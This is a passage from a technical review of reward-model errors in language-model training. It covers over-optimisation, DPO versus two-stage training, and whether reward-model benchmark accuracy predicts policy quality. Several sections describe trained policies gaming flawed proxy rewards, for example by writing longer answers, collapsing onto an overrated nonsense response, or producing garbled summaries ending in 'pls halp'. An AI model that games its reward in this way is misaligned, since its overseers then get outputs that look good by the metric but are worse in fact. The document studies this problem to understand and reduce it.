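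Their argument starts from the gradient of the policy's objective. A change in the policy affects its score in two ways. It changes which responses the policy produces, and it changes the data for the next reward model and hence the scores themselves. Standard training follows only the first effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that including the second amounts to adding a correction to each response's reward. If the reward model learns by squared error, a simplified version of the corrected score is

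r̂ − γ · k · (r̂ − r),

where r is the true reward, γ is a chosen strength, and k measures how strongly the response's score depends on the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the score of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. A policy that took account of future retraining would avoid overrated responses, because it would expect their scores to fall.

They demonstrated the problem in a simulation with ten-dimensional actions instead of text. The true reward was highest at one point, and a small neural network learned it from the 50 most recent samples. Under standard training, the policy first moved towards the best point and then drifted away. With the correction, it settled there. Each iteration added five samples, so the network learned from only the last ten iterations and may have lost accuracy in the rest of the space. The failure was particularly likely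 when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network could greatly improve standard training.

When γ · k equals 1, the corrected score is the true reward. The formula requires the true reward, which is unavailable in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues propose a second version that estimates the error from successive reward models. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the earlier model probably scored it too high, so the method penalises that response further.

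They tested both versions on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt, and the method selected one for the policy to imitate. The reward model was a small network with only its last layer trainable, and a frozen Llama model provided the preference labels. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the final policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

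| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from true preferences, against standard retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction from successive reward models, against standard retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Correction from true preferences, against correction from successive reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The first comparison is unfair because, although both policies benefited from true preferences through the reward model's training labels, only the corrected one also used them to choose among its responses. Much of the gain could come from this extra information, as it could in the auditing experiments of Wang, Du and colleagues. The second comparison avoids this problem, and the lead there is 5 percentage points when ties are counted. The p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test.

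All three rows compare trained policies with one another, so they don't show that standard retraining made the language model worse than it was at the start, which the term "alignment collapse" suggests. The evidence for collapse comes from the simulation, and the language model trial mainly shows a small improvement in average performance.

### Degrading the reward model by a known amount

None of these trials degraded a language model's reward model by known amounts while holding everything else fixed, and then measured the true reward of the resulting policy. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy and the number of comparisons, Fisch and colleagues varied the bias in the pairs, and Gauthier and colleagues varied the size of the network in their simulation. In each case the error in the scores was a by-product of another change, so the researchers did not control its size or kind.

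The experiment would be straightforward with a gold reward. Researchers could construct the learned score directly as

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) + κ · d(x, y),

where r is the gold reward, d is a chosen pattern of errors and κ sets its size. The preference labels would come from the gold reward and stay the same throughout. For each κ, the researchers would train one policy to maximise the score, one to match its margins, one with MADPO's weights and one with the doubly robust loss. DPO would provide a baseline that κ cannot affect, because it never uses the score. Several runs per setting would show how much of any difference is chance, and comparing policies at equal KL divergence would prevent a method from looking robust merely because it had learned less.

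The form of d matters as much as its size. A d proportional to the gold reward would only have the same effect as changing beta. Independent noise on each response would test the prediction that errors on close pairs do more harm under MADPO than under distillation. A bonus for length would imitate a bias that many judges share and show whether the correct labels in the doubly robust loss can cancel that bias.

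Testing large reward errors on very rare responses requires separate runs with many random seeds. Such errors would hardly affect distillation and MADPO, but reinforcement learning might encounter them in one run and not in the next.

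## Comparisons with training that has no separate reward model

DPO cannot inherit errors from a separate reward model, but its implicit reward, β · log(π / π₀), can also be wrong. Omitting the separate model therefore improves robustness only if the implicit reward has fewer or less harmful errors than a separate model would.

### Over-optimisation in direct training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a variant whose loss stops increasing a pair's scaled implicit margin, β · h, once it reaches 1. The paper tested each loss with seven values of β to produce different amounts of KL divergence. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, at four checkpoints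 during one pass through the data and again at the end.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, much like the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The policies with the weakest constraint on KL divergence tended to peak after only a quarter of the data, about 23,000 pairs, and then declined as their divergence kept growing, so repeated passes over the same pairs did not cause the decline. The smallest model diverged furthest and over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the most stable loss, and with the largest model its win rate declined little or not at all. A length penalty changed the curves but did not prevent over-optimisation, so growing length cannot fully explain it.

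Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted these win rates about as well as their formula for reinforcement learning. With 256 posts, a single win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many runs. The study shows that direct training over-optimises, but it had no two-stage runs, so it does not show whether direct training over-optimises more or less than reinforcement learning.

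Over-optimisation is more surprising in DPO because DPO never generates responses during training and so cannot search for ones that score too highly. The paper's explanation is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives the first two equal probability. The data compare these two twice, with opposite results. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. That could be 50% each, or almost nothing each with nearly all the probability on the third response, which was never compared with either.

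A separate reward model would not learn the third response's quality from these labels either. However, if its score for that response stayed close to its scores for the other two, the KL penalty in the second stage would keep the policy near the reference. The DPO loss measures drift only on the responses in the data, so it does not penalize shifting probability to the third one.

The researchers tested this explanation on a small network that chose among 27 sequences. They first trained it on three of the sequences with supervised learning, then on a single comparison. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, although the amounts varied a lot between repeated runs. In the language models, the probability of the chosen summaries fell during training, but win rates improved at first. Output can therefore improve while the chosen responses lose some probability,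 and the harm depends on which responses gain it.

Direct training can be designed to protect against such shifts, as in χPO and Liu and colleagues' method. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes PEPO, which uses an ensemble to add pessimism to DPO. PEPO needs neither an explicit reward model nor knowledge of the policy that generated the data.

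### When the policy cannot represent the true reward

More data would eventually solve the problem of the unjudged response, but DPO can fail even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. It is equivalent to two-stage training only if the policy class contains the exact optimum of the penalised objective. Gopalan and colleagues show that when the class does not contain it, DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's true choices, on average over the pairs in the data.

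In the earlier three-response example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy's single parameter, θ, makes their probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it makes all three equally likely. Relative to C, the implicit rewards of A and B are βθ and −βθ, whereas their true rewards are 1 and 2. No value of θ can match both, since raising A's implicit reward lowers B's by the same amount.

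If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets βθ close to 1 to match that margin. The table gives the results for β = 1, calculated from the example with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

| Training | θ | Probability of B | Average true reward | Average true reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 1.0 | 9% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
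| DPO, mostly A against B | −0.5 | 51% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, mostly B against C | −2.0 | 87% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Two-stage, correct reward model | −1.0 | 66% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

Two-stage training has the highest value in the last column because it maximises that quantity directly. When most comparisons are between B and C, DPO achieves a higher true reward, but only by moving further from the reference policy, and the added penalty exceeds the gain in reward. The comparison of the two methods also favours two-stage training by assuming a perfect reward model.

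### How AuxDPO repairs the mismatch

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the data an extra trainable number, δ, to account for the part of its reward that the policy cannot express. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(β · h + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)).

Without a restriction, the δ values could explain all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty,

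λ · ‖average of δ(y) · ∇log π₀(y)‖²,

where ∇log π₀(y) is the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters, taken at the reference policy. The average of reward times this gradient is the direction in which reinforcement learning would first move the policy. If δ contributes nothing to that average, adding it to the reward leaves the direction unchanged.

In the example, the three gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so δ must be the same for A and B. The true rewards of A and B relative to C are then their implicit rewards, −0.5 and 0.5, plus a δ of 1.5. AuxDPO learns βθ = −0.5 whichever pair is most common, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

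AuxDPO matches two-stage training only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and two-stage training gives θ = −0.053. At β = 1, the values are −0.5 and −1.0, so AuxDPO moves θ half as far.

The penalty also works differently in a large model. With 100,000 pairs there are at most 200,000 δ values, but making the penalty exactly zero requires them to satisfy one equation for each of perhaps billions of parameters. Unless the gradients are linearly dependent, the only exact solution is δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. Any benefit must then come from a λ small enough that the equations hold only approximately, a case the theory does not cover.

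In practice, AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO or IPO did. Gopalan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They did not train a two-stage policy, so the experiment does not show whether AuxDPO gets closer to one.

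### Which model is too limited

Real reward models also have limitations, which can reverse the ranking. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on the penalised objective with the true reward, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
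| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Both approaches reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class does not** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, the two approaches perform equally well, even when both models are too limited. In that case, an online version of DPO, which collects comparisons of the policy's latest responses, can outperform either approach. But when only the policy is too limited, online DPO cannot overcome the disadvantage.

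Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses each token before the rest of the response exists. The policy's probabilities must therefore reflect both how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference policy is to generate them. However, developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its largest policy had 175 billion.

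The harder target can also require more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model restricted to k features can achieve a mean squared error of roughly k · log(d) / n, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d / n. They cite evidence that an effective reward model may need 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features and ignoring constants, the reward model's error would be lower by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. However, the reward model's bound requires an estimator that is impractical to compute. Their bound for a practical estimator is not below DPO's minimum error at the sample sizes for which they prove that minimum, so the theory does not establish an advantage for ordinary reward models.

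Their experiments used GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters, with another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward in the second stage, two-stage training did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO did better. The second result may partly reflect better labels, because online DPO learned from true preferences on fresh responses, whereas the weak reward model learned from a fixed dataset. In a separate test on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

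### The case for a separate reward model

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) first proved that the two approaches have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and the policy class contains the optimum. They then compared the approaches under conditions close to these by training Pythia models on the TL;DR data. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same comparisons, and the reward model had only one extra layer.

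Both arms also trained the policy with the DPO loss, so differences between DPO and PPO as optimisers could not affect the comparison. In the two-stage arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. Across three training runs, GPT-4o rated the resulting policies above those from ordinary DPO. A round of this training also improved a policy that had already finished DPO, even though the reward model was trained on no human labels beyond those used for DPO.

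Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Both arms took the same number of gradient steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new pairs barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. The separate reward model predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was also better at picking summaries in best-of-n. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the data are enough to learn a good judge but not to learn a good policy directly. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy worked almost as well in best-of-n as models the same size as the policy.

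In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the related explanation that implicit reward models are worse because they have to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of reward model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but generated no correct routes. A policy can therefore have an accurate implicit reward and still produce bad responses.

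Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. Raising the probability of one word takes probability from alternatives at the same point, including synonyms. They showed this with prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement, using four handwritten answers that agreed and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The test used very few answers, but implicit models also did worse on paraphrases and translations in larger tests on UltraFeedback, with six language models of one to eight billion parameters.

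A separate reward model also lets developers look for errors before they train the policy, for example with Luo and colleagues' check for particular failures. Developers can compute DPO's implicit reward for any response, but only after training the policy, which by then reflects any errors in that reward. They can also regularise a separate reward model without directly constraining the policy, as in Fisch and colleagues' distillation method.

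### The case for direct training

The best argument for DPO is that it does not search for responses that a faulty reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning could find the rare nonsense response in the earlier example and then train the policy to produce it almost every time. DPO might still raise that response's probability by accident, but no stage of training would reward the policy for finding it. Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO's advantage over PPO in the original DPO paper fits their case of a weak reward model, because that paper's reward model started from GPT-2-large.

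When Razin and colleagues trained reward models on general chat and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the separate, explicit ones or better. The paraphrase result therefore applies to changes of wording within a familiar subject and does not show that explicit models generalise better everywhere.

The average difference in quality between the approaches may also be small compared with the effect of the data. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues found an 8% improvement from better preference data and a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. The same review puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times that of DPO, and the money saved by using DPO could pay for more or better labels.

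*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares methods for training Qwen2.5 models, using the same software, optimiser and set of maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online reinforcement learning method solved 58.0% of test problems, compared with 49.1% for DPO. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the larger models. The ranking of the other methods changed with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, was the worst of the main offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. These results provide little evidence about errors in a learned reward model, because maths answers are easy to check.

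Li also compared DPO with 19 variants, including cDPO and a version of β-DPO, using five training runs each. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. The test could have missed useful gains, since even a lead of 4.1 points was not significant. Still, the results give little reason to expect that changing the DPO loss will make up for the lack of fresh responses.

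Developers can collect fresh responses without full reinforcement learning. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier studies got much better results by periodically gathering new pairs from the updated policy than by training DPO on a fixed dataset. This still avoids a separate reward model if people label the new pairs, but if a reward model labels them, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, its ranking errors can again affect the policy.

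## Reward-model accuracy and the quality of the trained model

A developer with several candidate reward models usually picks the one with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy is quick to measure. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested a typical reward model with eight billion parameters in about eight minutes, whereas each policy they trained with PPO took two days on 16 GPUs. But this choice makes sense only if accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n fairly well, but it predicts those of reinforcement learning much less reliably.

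### Accuracy in a controlled comparison

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on the prompts of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and then the value of

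(gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy) / (gain in gold reward from optimising the gold reward itself).

They call this a measure of regret, although a higher value means less regret. Its Spearman rank correlation with accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. They also scored the most accurate proxy for each gold reward, giving it 1 if its policy was the best, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

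These correlations may be higher than a developer should expect. The ten reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, whereas real candidates also differ in their data, size and starting model. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 separate experiments would.

Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO, which optimises harder, when it compared very good responses with middling ones. Accuracy on mathematical prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on those prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the overall correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error, another common test of reward models, had almost no correlation with the results (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

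If reward errors were simple noise, accuracy would be all a developer needed. With independent normal noise, as in the earlier example, let ρ be the correlation between the learned score and the gold reward. The reward model then orders a random pair correctly with probability a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/180°, and a fraction ρ² of any rise in the learned score is a real improvement. Combining the two gives

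real share of the improvement = cos²(180° · a).

If a reward model's errors were independent noise, half of the improvement would be real at an accuracy of 75%, and 90% of it at an accuracy of 90%. Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically and found that some of their best-of-n results were far from it. Under strong optimisation, the gold reward hardly declined with one gold model, but with another it declined for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. The errors were therefore not just independent noise.

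### Benchmark scores and results after training

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, and on most of them a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The Pearson correlation between the benchmark score and the average result was 0.87.

They then used PPO with 17 reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

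| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model line and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a different model, Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

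Across all 17 runs, the Pearson correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.72, but it becomes −0.72 when the three poor reward models are excluded. For best-of-16, the correlation over the same 14 reward models is still 0.66. The benchmark can therefore be used to rule out a bad reward model for PPO, but it could not rank the acceptable ones here. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy.

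Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. The highest-scoring of their 17 reward models, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, came from a different line and improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. However, only three of the reward models came from another line, and all three started from the same model. Wang, Du and colleagues found that policies exploited a proxy to almost the same extent in same-family and different-family pairings, so how much lineage matters may depend on the models and the training setup.

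Other comparisons also find a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score did not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. Policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

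*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before their verdict. On three benchmarks, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated with the quality of the trained policies at only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22. On one of the benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.95 when a verdict counted as correct only if its rationale was also sound. The reward models' verdict accuracies on that benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken their correlation with policy quality even if accuracy mattered a great deal.

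*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its own benchmark have Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, while the correlations for two other benchmarks are between 0.03 and 0.14. These values are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were ranked. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these figures neither establish nor rule out a link.

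### Accurate scores that barely vary

One reason for the weak link is that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores, which affects how fast a policy learns. Consider a policy with a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response to a prompt, and probabilities proportional to exp(logit). Let V be the policy's average score. Raising the logit of response y changes V at the rate

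π(y) · A(y), with A(y) = r̂(y) − V.

A(y) is the advantage of the response. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, V rises at a rate equal to the sum of π(y)² · A(y)² over all responses. Since no probability exceeds 1, this sum is at most the sum of π(y) · A(y)², which is the variance of the scores over the policy's responses. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write therefore makes learning very slow, even if it ranks every response correctly.

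Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this argument to neural networks. They prove that the time needed to raise any reward, including the true reward, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to (variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises this lower bound tenfold. For the simple policy above, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good response a much higher score than any other, so the policy soon learns to produce it.

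Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without improving the reward model. They trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses by other models. A sixth proxy ranked responses exactly as the gold reward did but gave them scores that were closer together.

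After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on responses by other models. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations do not show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six proxies and one was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Razin and colleagues say the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models.

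Early in training, some proxies raised the gold reward faster than direct training on the gold reward did, because their scores varied more. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. More accurate proxies typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. High score variance can therefore make up for low accuracy in short training runs, but not in long ones.

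Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65 to 91, and the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest rise in learned score, but much of that rise did not appear in the gold reward because the reward model was inaccurate.

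Best-of-n does not have this problem, because a perfectly accurate reward model always gives the best of the n responses the highest score. This probably explains part of the difference between best-of-n and PPO in the correlational studies.

Low variance can also limit how much a better reward helps on individual prompts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy with an AI judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct. The estimates stayed accurate as the policy's answers changed, and the average reward never exceeded the true share of correct answers. The method also ranked the answers to each prompt better than an ordinary judge, but this helped in only a minority of updates. In the other groups of answers, the policy could learn little from either reward.

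### Errors that do little harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use the same gradient to ask which reward errors affect training. In the simplest case, each response's logit changes at the rate

d(logit of y)/dt = π(y) · A(y).

A response's logit rises in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. In the more general version, responses share features, so each response also moves the logits of similar responses in the same direction. Two kinds of reward-model error usually do little damage.

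A reward model's error can be harmless if the response still scores below the policy's initial average. Suppose the average score is 0.2 and a response with a true reward of −0.8 scores −0.1. The response is badly overrated, but its advantage is negative, so training lowers its logit. With exact gradients and small steps, the policy's average score never falls, so the advantage stays negative throughout training. A standard accuracy test would still count a mistake if this response were paired with a better one that scored even lower. The error does matter if the low-scoring response is actually the best one, or if it closely resembles responses that score well.

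Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces have a tiny effect on the gradient, because each response's contribution is multiplied by its probability, π(y). Shang and colleagues prove that for any fixed training time T, the policy trained on the learned reward stays close to the one trained on the true reward if the wrongly scored responses are rare enough at the start. Their condition is very strict. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and feature vectors have length at most 1. To guarantee that the two policies stay within 1% of each other in total variation distance up to T = 1, the wrongly scored responses must have a combined initial probability below about one in two million. For T = 10, the limit is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

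This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which a nonsense response with a probability of one in a million took over the policy. The theorem covers a fixed training time and bounded rewards, whereas the example described the policy at the end of optimisation, however long that took. An error can therefore ruin the fully optimised policy but be harmless in any practical run. If the nonsense scores 2 and the many other possible responses score 0, the logit equation implies that its probability p initially grows at a rate of about 2p². Starting from one in a million, it would need about 500,000 units of time to become common, which is about five million steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

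Real training estimates gradients from sampled responses instead of computing them exactly, which makes the effect of rare errors less predictable. In a run of 600 steps with 512 responses each, like those of Wang, Du and colleagues, there is a 26% chance of drawing the nonsense at least once. If it is drawn, the update can have a noticeable effect because it is not scaled down by the response's low probability. The theorem concerns the combined probability of all wrongly scored responses. A bias towards length therefore does not count as a rare error, because long-winded answers are not rare as a group, even though each one is extremely unlikely.

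### An error that speeds up learning

Some reward-model errors can improve the trained model. Consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and starting probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%, numbers adapted from a demonstration by Shang and colleagues. The average reward is 0, so the advantages equal the rewards. If the reward model scores all three correctly, the first response's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the second's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second rises much faster, despite its lower reward, because that response is ten times as likely.

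Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. The average score drops to −0.9, and only the best response has a positive advantage. The table shows what the logit equation gives in both cases, without a KL penalty.

| Time | Best response, correct scores | Average true reward | Best response, mediocre one underrated | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
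| 5 | 3% | 0.68 | 14% | 0.08 |
| 13 | 2% | 0.76 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 140 | 1% | 0.80 | more than 99% | 1.00 |
| 570 | 90% | 0.98 | more than 99% | 1.00 |

With correct scores, the policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time. It then changes slowly, because the best response is only slightly better and has become very rare. With the error, the policy reaches the best response more than 40 times as fast. Until about time 10, however, the policy trained on correct scores has the higher average true reward.

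The initial variance is 0.82 with correct scores and only 0.19 with the error, so choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would be a mistake here. The run with correct scores is the slow one, and it stalls because its variance falls to about 0.008 as the policy settles on the mediocre response.

The same mechanism can make an error harmful even when the best response always gets the highest score. Suppose the second response is as bad as the third, with a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it at 0.8. The probabilities then change exactly as in the case with correct scores, so for hundreds of units of time the policy almost always gives a bad response. This reward model would pass a test that checked only whether the best response scored higher than each of the others.

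Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If its starting probability is p, the time needed is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with correct scores, and at most proportional to 1/p when the mediocre response gets the lowest score. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly as p falls and, ignoring constants, is only about 3 when p is one in a million.

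The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax policy, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. The main theorem also assumes that the responses share no features. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy find the best one, so underrating the mediocre one could be harmful. A good answer and a slightly better one often have a lot in common, so it is unclear how often underrating mediocre responses would help a real language model.

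There is some evidence that language models can get stuck in this way. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints led it to learn both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked well even though one was much easier. The test supports the explanation of how a policy stalls, but a program checked the answers rather than a learned reward model.

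### Accuracy measures that allow for harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used their analysis to change which mistakes count against a reward model's accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count the error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average score for that prompt, which they estimate from ten sampled responses. A weighted version also gives more weight to pairs that the policy is likely to produce.

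The study trained four policies with one to three billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination, and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table gives Spearman correlations, calculated from the study's published results, between each measure and the gain in gold reward.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
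| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy did clearly better for the two Llama policies and made little or no difference for the others. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of these correlations does. Weighting by probability did not help consistently. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns with another dataset, another gold reward and a GPT judge, and they describe reliable evaluation of reward models as an open problem. They note as a limitation that rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward.

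They measured accuracy on the same prompts used for training. When they used RewardBench 2 prompts instead, the correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold reward were negative. A developer who relies on a public benchmark is also measuring accuracy on prompts that differ from the training prompts.

The effect of training against a reward model can depend heavily on the policy, as the results for InternLM2 with 1.8 billion parameters show. Its ordinary accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, about average among the 13 reward models. It produced the largest gain of any reward model for the OLMo policy and the smallest for the larger Llama policy. Training the Qwen policy against it lowered the gold reward by 1.0, while every other reward model raised it by at least 2.0. After training against it, the smaller Llama policy won fewer than 1% of comparisons with its own starting point.

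## Evidence from human raters and deployed systems

A few researchers have had people, rather than a gold model, judge policies optimised to different degrees. Several developers have also described learned rewards that went wrong in products. This evidence is closer to ordinary use than simulations are, but it rarely isolates one cause.

### Summaries that people rated

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured over-optimisation with human ratings in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two years before Gao and colleagues' simulations. They used PPO to train several policies to summarise Reddit posts, with the same reward model but different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written.

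Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped, until higher predicted preference corresponded to lower actual preference. The paper plots the turning point but doesn't give its value. One policy well past that point had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so this is about 5 nats per token, which means the supervised model would typically have given each token a probability below 1%.

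The over-optimised summaries are still recognisably about their posts, but all follow one garbled template. All eight published examples contain the phrase "negatively effecting", and seven end with a plea such as "pls halp". The reward model had apparently learned to reward relevance to the post but not to penalise this style, which no sensible summary in its training data would have had.

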